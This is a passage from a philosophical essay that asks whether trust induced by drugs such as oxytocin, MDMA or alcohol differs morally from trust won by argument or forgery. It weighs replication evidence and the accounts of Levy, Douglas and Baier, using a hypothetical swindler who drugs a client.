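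Investors who took oxytocin sent more money than the placebo group, although they held the same beliefs about the trustees and did not expect to get more back. Kosfeld and colleagues suggested that oxytocin had reduced their aversion to betrayal. On Hawley's account, trusting someone involves believing that the person has a commitment, so it is doubtful whether these investors trusted more. They may only have become less cautious with people. Sending more didn't make them richer, because investors who sent 12 units earned slightly less on average than those who sent 4 or 8.

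The statistical evidence was also weak for such a famous finding. Kosfeld and colleagues tested only for an increase in transfers, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 3% of the time. A test for a difference in either direction would have given a figure of about 6%, just above the conventional limit of 5%.

### The failed replications

The largest effect came from a different task. In 2010 Moïra Mikolajczak and colleagues asked 60 men to answer questions about their sex lives and put the answers in an envelope. The experimenter promised not to look, but told the men they could seal the envelope and even tape it. On a scale from 1 (taped) to 3 (left open), men who had taken oxytocin averaged 2.53 and the others 1.23. The difference was more than two standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

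The same laboratory twice failed to repeat its 2010 result. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports averages of 2.13 with oxytocin and 2.19 without it among 95 men, and 2.06 and 2.14 among another 61. In the first attempt the envelope held the men's criticisms of the experimenters, but the second used the original questions. One possible explanation is that the experimenter in 2010 knew who had taken oxytocin and unintentionally treated those men differently. The later experimenters did not know.

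The trust game results were no better. A 2015 review by Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough discussed six studies that had failed to reproduce the Zurich result. The review combined seven trust-game studies and estimated an increase in trust of 0.077 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty that easily included zero. That would be about a quarter of a unit in the Zurich game, where the original difference was 1.5 units.

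Defenders of the 2005 result reasonably replied that the students in Zurich had sat at tables together for five minutes before the game and could talk, whereas players in the later studies had no such contact. Perhaps oxytocin raises trust only after some social contact. *Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this idea with 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some of the men first sat together in groups of eight, while the others never met. The researchers had publicly registered their prediction that oxytocin would raise trust more among the men who had met, but it had no effect on those men's trust. Oddly, the men who had met also felt less connected to one another than the men who had not.

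Fehr also worked on this study. The team concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed" (Leng, Leng and Ludwig, 2022, *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*). Leng and colleagues add that nobody is sure how the spray would work. Some of it passes into the blood, so changes in brain activity may be responses to its effects elsewhere in the body.

Small studies could easily have kept the dispute going, because believers and sceptics could both have cited the same results. In Kurokawa, Kinari and colleagues' *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* (2021), 96 investors in Osaka played almost exactly the Zurich game. Those who had taken oxytocin sent 8.1 units on average, and the others sent 6.9. The gap was nearly as large as in Zurich, but the amounts varied so much between people that it was not statistically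 significant.

### Men who trust little

The 2020 data contained one hint of an effect. Among men who never met, oxytocin seemed to make those who had shown a low disposition to trust on an earlier questionnaire more trusting. Declerck and colleagues had not predicted this and warned readers to treat it with caution.

Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*. They recruited 359 low-trusting men and registered their prediction in advance. Those who took oxytocin sent about 15% more money than those who took a placebo. When the researchers added 219 low-trusting men from an earlier study, the increase was 16.9%. The trial appeared in *PNAS* in August 2026. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* stresses that the effect is not general, and that nobody yet knows why it occurs or whether it extends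 to women.

This is better evidence than the 2005 experiment, because the trial was much larger and tested one prediction. The combined figure adds less than it seems to if the prediction came from the earlier data, as appears likely. Fehr has been involved in the original claim, its withdrawal and its partial return, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

Even if the effect is real, it is far too weak for Ben's purposes. Investors had only €12 each, according to AlphaGalileo's copy of the announcement, so a 15% increase in the average transfer is less than €1.60. That is little evidence of whether a spray could persuade anyone to hand over $50,000.

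It also matters whether someone who has taken oxytocin would still notice that Ben was a crook. In an earlier experiment by Mikolajczak's group, oxytocin increased trust in partners who seemed reliable or neutral, but not in those who seemed unreliable. More worryingly, in *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* (Xu, Becker and Kendrick, 2019), men who took oxytocin accepted more advice about everyday social problems from women introduced as counsellors, even when the advice was worse than their own solutions. They did not rate the women as more trustworthy. Oxytocin findings have replicated so poorly that it would be unwise to rely on either result.

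### MDMA and cooperation

Users of MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, often say it makes them feel close to other people, and psychiatrists are studying it as an aid to psychotherapy. *MDMA Increases Cooperation and Recruitment of Social Brain Areas* (Gabay, Kempton and colleagues, 2019) tested its effect on cooperation in 20 men. Each man played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in two sessions, after taking MDMA in one and a placebo in the other. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or compete. They do better if both cooperate than if both compete, but each can gain by competing while the other cooperates.

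MDMA roughly doubled the odds that the men would cooperate with trustworthy opponents, who usually cooperated themselves. A man who would otherwise have cooperated half the time would do so two-thirds of the time. With untrustworthy opponents, the increase was smaller and could easily have been chance. The men reacted just as strongly when an opponent let them down, but they more readily went back to cooperating afterwards.

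The experiment is too small to show that people on MDMA can still tell whom to trust. Its estimate of the drug's effect on cooperation with untrustworthy opponents was so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as the one for trustworthy opponents, or slightly negative. The men also rated their trust in the other player during the game, and MDMA did not change those ratings, so they may have cooperated more because they were more forgiving.

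Other experiments show a similar gap between feeling close to people and trusting them. In *Acute effects of MDMA on trust, cooperative behaviour and empathy*, Borissova, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) gave 25 people who had used MDMA before both the drug and a placebo, a week apart. On MDMA they felt euphoric and closer to others, but they did not rate strangers' faces as significantly more trustworthy, or invest significantly more of a notional £500 with entrepreneurs whose faces they saw. The review *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and "Entactogens"* cites one study in which MDMA made people more generous to a friend but not to a stranger, and another in which it had no effect on trust in an unknown partner.

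A swindler who slipped MDMA into a stranger's drink might therefore make her happy and affectionate without making her trust him. If she already trusted him, the drug might make her quicker to forgive a broken promise.

### Alcohol, sedatives and truth drugs

*Alcohol does not influence trust in others or oxytocin* (Wenger, Hamm and colleagues, 2023) reports that men did not rate faces as more trustworthy after drinking alcohol, although people commonly say that a few drinks make them more trusting. The researchers gave vodka and orange juice to 56 men and water and orange juice to another 20. The men rated the trustworthiness of 30 faces before and after drinking. On a scale from 30 to 150, the average fell from 95 to 92 in both groups. The men who drank vodka were in a better mood, though, and said they were slightly more likely to take various risks.

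These results suggest that alcohol reduces caution without increasing trust, but the men knew what they were drinking, and rating a photograph carried no risk. A drunk client might rate Ben's face exactly as she would when sober but still sign his contract, because she no longer cares about the small print. Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed in 1990 that alcohol narrows people's attention to whatever is most obvious. If so, Ana would notice Ben's friendliness but forget the questions she meant to ask about his accounts.

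Researchers have studied sedatives much less as possible causes of trust. These drugs can reduce anxiety, slow thinking and stop people from forming memories. A sedated patient may chat and follow instructions during a minor operation but remember almost none of it the next day. Her cooperation would be poor evidence that she trusted the surgeon, which is one reason doctors ask for consent beforehand.

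The CIA spent years looking for drugs that would make people confide in an interrogator. The record of the US Senate's 1977 hearing on its MKUltra programme covers 149 subprojects, some of which involved giving drugs to people without their knowledge. A planning document from 1955 lists the substances the agency wanted, including one that would make a person more inclined to depend on someone else. Nothing in the record shows that the agency found a reliable drug of this kind, but the record is incomplete because CIA officers destroyed most of the programme's files in 1973.

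Much earlier, in 1961, George Bimmerle, a member of the agency's staff, had written in its internal journal that no truth serum existed. Barbiturates, a class of sedatives, could make people talk more freely, but what they said mixed fact, fantasy and deceit. In a Yale experiment he cited, some volunteers kept to an invented cover story under sedation, so an interrogator who mistook their talkativeness for trust would have believed it.

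### A natural case of unusual trust

People can have a lasting disposition to approach strangers without taking a drug, as in Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. People with the syndrome lack a small stretch of chromosome 7 and usually have learning difficulties. Many are strikingly friendly and start conversations with people they have never met. In 1999 Ursula Bellugi and colleagues reported that people with Williams syndrome rated photographs of strangers as more approachable than other people did.

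People with Williams syndrome do respond to some warning signs. In 2006 Elisa Frigerio and colleagues found that they rated happy faces as unusually approachable, but not unhappy ones. This gives them little protection against swindlers who smile. Many people with the syndrome are also very anxious about other things, such as loud noises, so their openness to strangers does not come from a general lack of caution. In this respect they resemble the investors in the 2005 experiment, who took more risks with people but not with a lottery.

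Friendliness can put people with Williams syndrome in danger. Marisa Fisher tested young adults with the syndrome and reported in 2014 that few walked away when a stranger tried to lure them, but most did after safety training. This suggests that people can learn to act cautiously even if strangers still seem friendly to them.

This kind of trust, like a small child's trust in its mother, is neither earned nor manipulated. The drug in Ana's coffee would make her similarly open towards Ben, but Ben would have caused that openness for his own ends, and Ana's family would have had no chance to learn that she needed protection.

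### Drugs in theft and assault

Criminals who drug their victims usually want someone who cannot resist, cannot think clearly or will not remember, and they seldom need to make the victim trusting. The drug is often alcohol, which the victim may have drunk willingly. Some robbery victims seem cooperative to bystanders and may hand over a bank card or password when asked, but this does not show that they trusted the thief.

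In such crimes, the thief often wins the victim's trust before using the drug. In January 2024 the US embassy in Colombia warned travellers about eight suspicious deaths of Americans in Medellín within two months. Several of the cases pointed to possible drugging and robbery, and several involved dating apps. When a thief meets his victim through a dating app, he manipulates her into trusting him with his profile and messages, as Mark did with Ana, and then gives her a drug that takes away her ability to decide and to protect herself.

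A blood test could therefore prove that Ben drugged Ana without showing why she gave him her savings. If she could not have explained what she was signing, she had lost the capacity to decide, and her signature is not evidence that she trusted him. If she understood the contract but also lent her car to a stranger that afternoon, the drug had probably made her less cautious in general. If she remained careful about everything except Ben, there is a stronger case that the drug changed her trust in him.

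The judge should also ask how Ana felt about Ben once the drug had worn off. The next morning, she might infer from having given him $50,000 that she must trust him, as she might after making a small loan. The drug would then have helped produce her trust, even if it only made her careless at the time.

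## Whether drugging differs in kind from psychological influence

If Ana's trust came from a drug, Ben can still ask why that is worse than winning it with words. Everything that changes her mind also changes her brain. When she reads the auditor's letter in case A, light reaches her eyes, nerve cells fire, and by the end of the page her brain chemistry is slightly different. Ben could say that the drug in her coffee only changed her brain more directly.

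Neil Levy, a philosopher who defends nudges, argues for what he calls the parity principle. Under this principle, the morality of intervening in a mind, whether one's own or another person's, depends on how the intervention affects the person, not on the means used.

One of Levy's arguments uses the extended mind thesis, the claim that mental states can extend beyond the skull. A man with a failing memory may use a notebook as other people use their memories. On this view, the notebook is part of his mind, so someone who changed its entries would alter his mind. Levy concludes in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal.

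The thesis that a mind can extend into a notebook is controversial, and odd to apply to brain technology because, as *Against Strong Ethical Parity* observes, brain stimulation relies on the idea that thinking goes on in the brain. Even if the thesis is true, it may give notebooks more protection without giving brains less. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, argue that if minds extend in this way, the right to mental integrity covers much more than people usually suppose. Rewriting the man's notebook might then wrong him in the same way as tampering with his memory.

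The parity principle does not require the thesis that minds extend past the skull, since one can reject that thesis and still doubt that the skull matters morally. But the principle does depend on what counts as an effect. Ana feels, says and does the same things in cases A and D. If nothing else counts, an honest Ben may as well use the drug as the record, and hardly anyone will believe that. But Ana's trust in case A rests on figures that she could discover to be wrong, while in case D it rests on no evidence. If that difference counts as an effect, Levy can condemn the drug without mentioning chemistry. He would then also have to condemn any purely psychological method that left her in the same condition, which seems a good consequence.

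### Direct and indirect interventions

The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in 2014 that it matters how an intervention reaches the brain. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, quotes their distinction between indirect and direct interventions. An indirect intervention, such as any conversation, reaches a person through the senses and then passes through psychological processes. A direct intervention reaches the brain by another route, and its effects are best understood as electrical, chemical or physical reactions.

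The distinction is supposed to matter because people have more control over some influences than others. Ana can think about the auditor's letter, question it and decide how much weight to give it, but the drug gives her nothing to think about, so she can't process or resist its influence. On this view, people have most control over the effects of what they consciously perceive, less over those of subliminal messages, and least over those of drugs and brain stimulation. Bublitz and Merkel add that mental states produced directly are less likely to reflect who the person really is.

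This describes Ben's methods fairly well. In case B, Ana could have caught the forgery with a ten-minute call to the auditor, whereas in case D there was no document to check.

Levy replies that indirect interventions can destroy control just as thoroughly as direct ones, and that some direct ones are harmless. He also thinks that indirect interventions at present threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb. Kassin and Kiechel falsely accused students of crashing a computer, and some of the students came to believe they had done it, although the accusation reached them only through their senses.

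A direct intervention doesn't always leave people helpless either. Someone who knows she has drunk three glasses of wine can put off signing a contract until the morning. Ana can't do this in case D because Ben has kept the drug secret, so her lack of control is due to the secrecy as well as the chemistry.

Bublitz and Merkel's own examples include both direct and indirect interventions. They object to a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite-enhancing substance and to an online shop that uses subliminal images, which enter through the eyes. In both cases, customers can't evaluate the influence. The route seems to matter only as a rough guide to whether people can evaluate an influence.

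### Douglas's right against mental interference

Thomas Douglas has tried to say more exactly what the drug and the subliminal image have in common. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, much like the widely accepted right against interference with their bodies. As the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) describes it, the right protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons bearing on the alteration. A judge could apply this to Ben by asking four questions:

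1. Did Ben change one of Ana's mental states?
2. Was the change significant?
3. Would the process have produced the same change whether or not there was any reason for it?
4. Had Ana kept her right, or had she waived it, for instance by consenting?

Four yes answers, counting only the first half of the last question, make a strong case that Ben infringed the right. The same answers may not settle every case, because Douglas claims only that the right covers some actions of this kind.

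Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, imagines two ways of making someone believe that it will soon rain. One is to stimulate the relevant part of her brain with electricity, which would work even under a clear sky. The other is to point to dark clouds, which would work only if the clouds were there. Pointing to the clouds influences her mind without interfering with it.

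In 2024, Douglas claimed only that altering someone's mental states by purely physical means is enough for interference. He left deception, threats and framing in a large grey area. The 2026 account goes further, because some psychological processes are also insensitive to reasons. If a subliminal message could make people want a Coke, it would do so whether or not they had any reason to want one.

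Douglas's other main example is conditioning, and he mentions loot boxes, packages of random prizes in computer games. Because the prizes arrive unpredictably, a player can come to crave the next box even if the box isn't worth the price. But conditioning can also track something real. If Ben's monthly reports bring good news for years, Ana may feel a glow whenever she sees his envelope, and the glow may fade if his results get worse. Whether conditioning is insensitive to reasons therefore depends on how narrowly one describes it. Learning from rewards responds to reasons fairly well in general, but much less when a seller has timed the rewards to keep people buying. It seems fairer to judge the seller by the narrower description.

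Flattery may also count as manipulation. In Drachman's experiment, praise worked even when it was inaccurate. If Ben's praise works on Ana in the same way and changes her attitude enough to matter, it is more like the drug than like the auditor's letter.

With the forged record, by contrast, Ana trusts Ben because the figures are good, and she would not have trusted him if they had been poor. It seems better to look only at what happens in Ana's mind, where she reasons in case B but not in case D, than at the whole sequence from forging to trusting. That sequence is arguably insensitive to the truth, because Ben would have forged good figures whatever his real results were. But if the process included everything Ben did beforehand, every successful lie would be mental interference, and the new concept would add little to the old one of deception.

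So drugging does differ in kind from forgery, but not because it is chemical. A subliminal image, if it worked, would belong in the same category as the drug. The right also covers a case that several tests for manipulation miss. Douglas points out that, on Noggle's account, a neuroscientist who secretly tinkers with someone's beliefs may not count as manipulating her unless the resulting beliefs are faulty. Under Douglas's test, an honest Ben's good intentions make no difference.

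How serious an interference is depends partly on the importance of the mental state it changes. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short piece about his own book, Douglas compares this with privacy, where a breach is worse if the information is more sensitive. A mental state can be important because many others depend on it, or because the person regards it as important. Douglas is unsure whether later effects count, for example whether slipping a mood-lifting drug into a gloomy person's coffee is a greater interference if the good mood leads to a passion for model trains. Ana's case raises the same question, since her trust in Ben may lead her to stop opening her bank statements.

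Some legal scholars would protect people only from interference that harms them. Ligthart objects that this would not protect someone whose brain is secretly stimulated to make her happier, which many people regard as a clear violation. Requiring harm might also clear the honest Ben of wrongdoing, since he makes Ana richer.

### The case of the gloomy housemate

Douglas's first argument for the right uses a series of imaginary cases. In one, Lucien has been gloomy and has refused to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and passes a small current through the parts of his brain that govern mood. His mood improves for a week, with no side effects. Most people will agree that the housemate has wronged him, and the question is how.

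Lucien's lack of a chance to refuse does not by itself explain why using the electrodes on him wronged him. Someone who compliments a stranger on his clothes also alters his mental states without giving him a chance to refuse, and does not wrong him. A right to refuse must therefore depend on some deeper right that covers the electrodes but not the compliment. Douglas looks for that right by changing the story to remove one possible explanation at a time.

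| Version | What is different | Explanation that no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | A brain tumour causes the gloom, and Lucien can do nothing about it | The housemate reduced his control over his mood |
| Spiked Coffee | A barista has been causing the gloom with a drug | The housemate made his mood less independent of other people's interference |
| Dream Modulation | The barista's drug makes him gloomy only in dreams that he never remembers | The housemate interfered with his rational or autonomous thinking |

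Douglas thinks the housemate still wrongs Lucien in each version, at least mildly. The remaining possible explanations are interference with his body and interference with his mind. To separate these, Douglas imagines a current that changes Lucien's brain to a similar degree without affecting any mental state. This seems a lesser wrong than altering his dreams, or at least a different one. Bodily interference therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a right against mental interference would explain the rest.

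The argument is careful, but it gets weaker as the cases get stranger. Many people will be sure that the housemate wrongs Lucien in the original story and much less sure about dreams that leave no trace. Someone who feels that the last two cases are equally wrong, because the wrong lies in sneaking up on a sleeping man with electrodes, doesn't need the new right to explain it.

*Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) offers a simpler and more persuasive comparison that is also much closer to Ben's conduct. A well-meaning barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant into a customer's coffee because the customer looks a little down. Another secretly puts in a mild asthma medicine because a customer looks a little wheezy. Both drugs help for a few hours and interfere with the body to a similar degree. Douglas and Forsberg think the first barista does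 something worse, or at least wrong in a different way. This difference seems to remain even if both drugs are perfectly safe, so it may not be explained by a suspicion that antidepressants are riskier.

The second argument is based on self-ownership. If people own themselves, they own their minds as well as their bodies, and ownership normally includes a right against interference. Douglas and Forsberg note that the case for this right may be stronger for the mind, because the leading accounts of the self treat it as more central than the body. Anyone who bases the right over the body on self-ownership would find it hard to reject this argument.

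Other readers may find the idea of owning a mind obscure. A further difficulty, raised by Ligthart, is that ownership may explain why people have such a right but does little to show what infringes it. Owning a house entitles Ana to keep burglars out, but not to stop her neighbours from cooking curry. Likewise, owning her mind can't entitle her to avoid every unwelcome argument. The reasons-insensitivity test has to distinguish infringements from permissible influence, and it needs its own support from cases like the two baristas.

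### The mere substitution defence

People defend many nudges by arguing that the nudges only replace one non-rational influence with another. Douglas argued in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (2022) that this defence would also excuse some drugging.

He compares two university cafeterias that want their customers to eat better. Staff in the first keep the healthiest food at eye level. Staff in the second release a safe drug into the air that gives anyone who inhales it a mild desire for flavours typical of vegetables. The spray is visible, and it is widely known that some cafeterias use such methods, but most customers don't suspect that this one does. Most people would find the spray more troubling than the food placement.

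The defence of the shelves has two premises and a conclusion:

1. All the influences that the nudge exerts on people's choices are of a kind that would have been present anyway.
2. An intervention doesn't wrong people if all its influences on their choices are of a kind that would have been present anyway.
3. Therefore the nudge doesn't wrong anyone.

Douglas grants that only morally relevant differences make two influences different in kind. Otherwise, the defence would fail because of morally irrelevant differences, such as whether Jack or Jill stocked the shelves.

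He then applies the argument to the spray. People's choices always have chemical causes. The hormone angiotensin II affects thirst, very low blood sugar makes people hungry and impatient, and serotonin influences whether they cooperate. The spray merely replaces some accidental chemical influences with others. The new influences are deliberate and push people towards different food, but that is also true of the rearranged shelves.

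Drugs and nudges both vary in strength, so a drug need not be stronger than a shelf arrangement, though someone might argue that it feels different. Staff could use a weak spray, and a salad placed at eye level may attract customers more or less than the bottled water that would otherwise have stood there.

A better answer is that the spray, unlike the shelves, deliberately changes customers' body chemistry without engaging their minds. Douglas replies that the right over one's body usually rests on something deeper, such as personal autonomy, which critics accuse nudges of infringing too. Defenders of nudges commonly say that an influence respects autonomy if people know such methods exist and can easily avoid them, and if it does not exploit their irrationality, but a spray could meet all these conditions and still seem wrong.

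Defenders of nudges can accept that such a spray wrongs nobody, or concede that some ordinary nudges wrong the people they influence. They can also look for a moral difference between the shelf and the spray, or insist that there is one without identifying it. Douglas thinks every option involves a significant concession, and he doesn't choose between them.

The defence of the spray seems too broad, because it would also excuse Ben if he gave Ana a weak dose of his drug. Ana's opinion of a stranger already depends a little on whether she has slept and eaten, so Ben could say that he had only replaced these accidental influences with a chemical of his own.

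This shows that nudges need a better defence, not that they are wrong. Levy defends them by arguing that they can give people reasons, as when patients hear a recommendation in a surgeon's choice of words. *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (2022) argues that this defence, too, would extend to some neurointerventions. It seems unlikely to extend to secret ones, because a customer who doesn't know about a spray can't take it as a recommendation.

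Ivanković, a philosopher who replied to Douglas in 2023, considered three other differences: physical invasiveness, how easily people can learn of the influence and avoid it, and whether some influence of that sort is inevitable. He concluded that none may be enough alone but that together they separate nudges from neurointerventions. This works well for the cafeterias, because something has to be at eye level while spraying is optional, and customers can see a shelf but have to breathe the air. It also makes the separation a matter of degree, since a well-advertised spray in a cafeteria that people can easily avoid would be closer to a nudge.

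### Wine, a shop spray and background music

In ordinary cases, whether drugging someone infringes her right depends heavily on the other conditions, which are lack of consent and a more than trivial effect. Suppose Ben takes Ana to dinner and orders wine. Alcohol relaxes her whether or not she has any reason to relax, so the process is insensitive to reasons. But she knows what wine does and chooses to drink it, which normally amounts to consent. If Ben has the waiter put vodka in her orange juice, she hasn't consented to the alcohol, and he infringes her right if the effect is more than trivial.

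The case is less clear if Ben keeps topping up her glass while she talks. She can see the wine, but she may lose count. Whether or not this infringes her right, it is careless about reasons if he hopes she will forget to ask about his accounts. Alcohol seems to reduce caution without increasing trust, so she may sign without trusting him any more than before.

Suppose a shop releases an odourless spray that makes customers slightly more trusting of the sales assistants. No known drug does this reliably, but if one did, it would increase trust whether or not customers had good reason to trust the assistants, and the customers would not have consented. The shop's best defence would be that the effect is too small to matter.

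A small average effect can hide a larger effect on a few people. Suppose the spray has no effect on 99 customers in 100, but the hundredth buys a $200 warranty he would otherwise have refused. Customers spend only $2 more on average, yet the change is significant for those who buy the warranty, and a chain with a million customers would sell 10,000 extra warranties for $2 million. The judge should ask how much the spray changed the people it affected, although it would be almost impossible to find out who they were.

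Background music is a harder case for Douglas's account. A cheerful song can lift people's mood whether or not they have anything to be cheerful about, which looks like a reasons-insensitive process. Yet few people think a café wrongs its customers by playing one. The account need not imply that it does, because the change in mood is usually slight. Customers also hear the music and can leave. Ligthart argues that people who choose to enter a crowded pub implicitly consent to much of what influences them there.

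These replies are reasonable, but they show that insensitivity to reasons is not enough to condemn an influence. They also allow that sound can sometimes infringe the right. Ligthart cites a network of legal experts who listed "strong noise" among the possible interferences with mental integrity under European law. Loud music that keeps a prisoner awake all night is a serious interference, even though it reaches him through his ears.

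### The antipsychotic case

The hardest case for the test is a drug that makes someone *more* responsive to reasons. Suppose Daniel, who has a psychotic illness, is convinced that his sister is poisoning his food. When she eats from his plate, he decides she has taken an antidote, and when a laboratory finds no poison, he decides she has bribed the chemist. After some weeks on an antipsychotic, his conviction weakens. He can take the laboratory's report seriously, and he begins to trust his sister again.

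The drug works by a process insensitive to reasons, so it might have made Daniel less suspicious even if his sister had really been poisoning him. If his doctors gave it to him without his consent, they altered an important mental state by this process, and the answers to the four questions count against them just as they do against Ben.

That result is less strange than it looks, because Douglas's right is *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. Human rights law takes a similar approach, as Ligthart explains. Medical treatment without consent typically infringes a person's bodily or mental integrity, but medical necessity can justify it. Sometimes there may be no infringement. Douglas describes a patient who agrees, while fully competent, that a doctor may restrain and sedate him if he becomes delirious. When the doctor later does so, the patient has probably waived his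 right.

The purpose of the treatment also matters. *The various faces of vulnerability* reports the view of Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds that interventions in response to someone's vulnerability should aim to enable or restore that person's autonomy as far as possible. Daniel's treatment meets this aim if it allows him to weigh evidence again. A drug that only made him too drowsy to complain about his food would not, although his family might find him just as easy to live with.

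Whether the doctors wronged Daniel is a separate question from whether his trust in his sister is genuine. The antipsychotic removes an obstacle to trusting her, and the laboratory report and her patience then give him reasons to do so. If he found a bottle of rat poison in her handbag, he would become suspicious again. His trust may therefore be earned, even though he could not have formed it without the drug. But a drug that directly made him trust his sister would leave him no better at recognising a poisoner.

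It therefore matters whether a drug produces a particular attitude, as Ben's does, or restores an ability that the person then uses to form her own attitudes. Suppose Ana panicked at the sight of any financial document after a previous adviser robbed her. A tablet that calmed her enough to read the auditor's letter would do for her roughly what the antipsychotic does for Daniel. If Ben slipped it into her coffee, he would still wrong her, but she might have good grounds for the trust she formed after reading the letter.

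Levy's principle gives the right answer here, because what matters is how Daniel's new trust depends on evidence, not the tablet that made it possible. But Bublitz and Merkel are also right that doctors need a stronger justification for forcing an injection on Daniel than for having a psychiatrist talk to him, because he can argue back in a talk but not against an injection.

Real treatment is rarely this clear-cut, because antipsychotics don't work for everyone and the same drug can both weaken a delusion and dull a person's thinking. A judge would have to find out whether Daniel now considers evidence about his sister or has merely stopped objecting.

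### The separate wrongs in case D

When Ben drugs Ana's coffee, he interferes with her body, interferes with her mind and deceives her. These wrongs usually occur together in a drugging, but slightly different cases involve some without the others.

| What Ben does | Wrongs her body? | Wrongs her mind? | Deceives her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges his record (case B) | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Slips an asthma medicine into her coffee | Yes | No | Yes |
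| Slips the trust drug into her coffee (case D) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Injects her with the trust drug by force and tells her what it is | Yes | Yes | No |
| Produces the same trust with a magnet held above her head while she sleeps | Doubtful | Yes | Only if he hides it afterwards |

No existing magnet could do what the last row describes, but a weaker version is realistic. Douglas and Forsberg imagine a budding neuroscientist who notices that her housemate has had a sore leg since running a half-marathon. She creeps into his room at night and uses magnetic stimulation to reduce the pain, without touching him. Existing devices can affect mood and cravings, and some could plausibly work from just above the scalp. She clearly does something wrong, but a rule against unwanted touching would not obviously cover it.

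One could reply that her magnet acts on the body because it changes the brain. Douglas answers in the 2024 paper that two rights can protect the same object against different things. A book's owner can complain if someone burns it, and its author can complain if someone copies the text. Similarly, a physical change in Ana's brain might be too slight to count as interference with her body but still change her mind a great deal. Treating case D only as an offence against her body would make Ben's conduct look about as serious as slipping her the asthma medicine.

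Ben deceives Ana twice. He first lets her believe that she is drinking ordinary coffee, and afterwards that she trusts him because of something she noticed about him. The second deception may last for years, and it gives her a false reason to rely on her judgement of people. Ben could end it by telling her the truth, but that would not undo what he had done to her body and mind.

None of this depends on what Ben does with the money, but the wrong to Ana's mind does depend on whether the drug worked. Suppose Ana had already decided to trust Ben after reading his genuine record, and the dose was too weak to have any effect. Ben would still have put a drug into her body and lied to her about the coffee, but he would not have interfered with her mind, and her trust would still be earned.

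## Testing trust by disclosure and consent

Ben could end his second deception by telling Ana about the drug. If she stopped trusting him at once, her trust had depended on her not knowing where it came from. In the disclosure test, a judge asks whether trust would survive if the trusting person learned how it came about. The judge can ask this without first settling what manipulation is. Baier proposes a similar test near the end of her article, though hers concerns something slightly different.

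### Baier's married couple

Baier allows that trust can be bad and that disappointing it can be right. Slaves and other people with little power, for example, may have excellent reasons to let down those who trust them. She therefore wants a way to tell when a trust relationship is morally decent. She tentatively proposes that such a relationship must be able to survive each party's knowing what the other relies on to keep it going.

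Baier's example is a traditional marriage in which the husband leaves the children's upbringing to his wife. At first they want the same things for the children, and he accepts decisions he does not fully understand, as people accept a plumber's. Then the wife secretly starts raising the daughters to overthrow men like their father. The husband counts on her fear of losing her home and her children if he catches her. Both may be behaving sensibly, and the marriage may last for years, but Baier thinks something in it is "morally rotten".

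If either spouse learned what the other was relying on, it would become less reliable. A husband who finds out that his wife counts on his blindness will start to look, and a wife who finds out that her husband counts on her fear has a motive to become less afraid and to use what freedom she has against him. Love and pride in doing a job well don't weaken in this way. A wife who learns that her husband counts on her love for the children won't love them any less. Baier is less sure about good nature and generosity, because some people mind others counting on these and some don't.

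Trust that depends partly on fear or ignorance can still pass the test. People rely partly on fear of the police to keep their neighbours from open crime, and they accept that intelligence officers keep secrets from them. Knowing this does not usually destroy their trust.

Here is how Ben's methods fare:

| Case | What Ben relies on | If Ana found out |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest Ben | Her interest in good results | She would go on trusting him |
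| A, dishonest Ben | Her ignorance of the planned theft | She would stop |
| B | Her not checking the figures | She would very probably stop |
| C | Her gratitude, her vanity and her hurry | The lie about Friday might end her trust, but the praise might go on working |
| D | The drug, and her not knowing about it | It depends on how strong the drug is |

The flattery in case C is a problem for the disclosure test. The men in Drachman's experiment liked someone who praised them even though they knew he wanted something. Ana might laugh when she learns that Ben praises every client, and still enjoy his praise.

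Unlike the disclosure test, which is about how a relationship started, Baier's test is about what keeps it going. Suppose the gifted beginner forges his record and then manages Ana's money well for ten years. She now has ten years of real statements, so he may no longer need the forgery. By Baier's standard, their relationship could have become decent even though it began with fraud. But he is probably still relying on her never finding out, because the forgery would make her wonder about the statements too.

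Failing the test does not prove that trust was corrupt. Baier warns that trust is "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots were healthy. If Ana spent a month questioning Ben's former clients and asking him to explain every gift, an honest Ben might lose patience and she might end up suspicious of everyone. Baier therefore suggests using the test mainly where some distrust already exists, though she admits this is a gamble that the surrounding arrangements are just. She also worries that the test examines relationships one pair at a time, when Ana's trust in Ben depends on her trust in the auditor, and his letter may depend on a bank's honesty.

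### Influences that survive disclosure

Passing the test does not prove much either. In 2013 Scott Halpern and colleagues gave seriously ill patients a form for recording what care they wanted near the end of life. When the researchers had pre-selected the option that put comfort first, 77% of patients chose it, compared with only 43% when they had pre-selected prolonging life. George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce and colleagues later ran a similar study and found that the pre-selected option still influenced people's choices when they were told about it, either before they chose or afterwards, when they could choose again.

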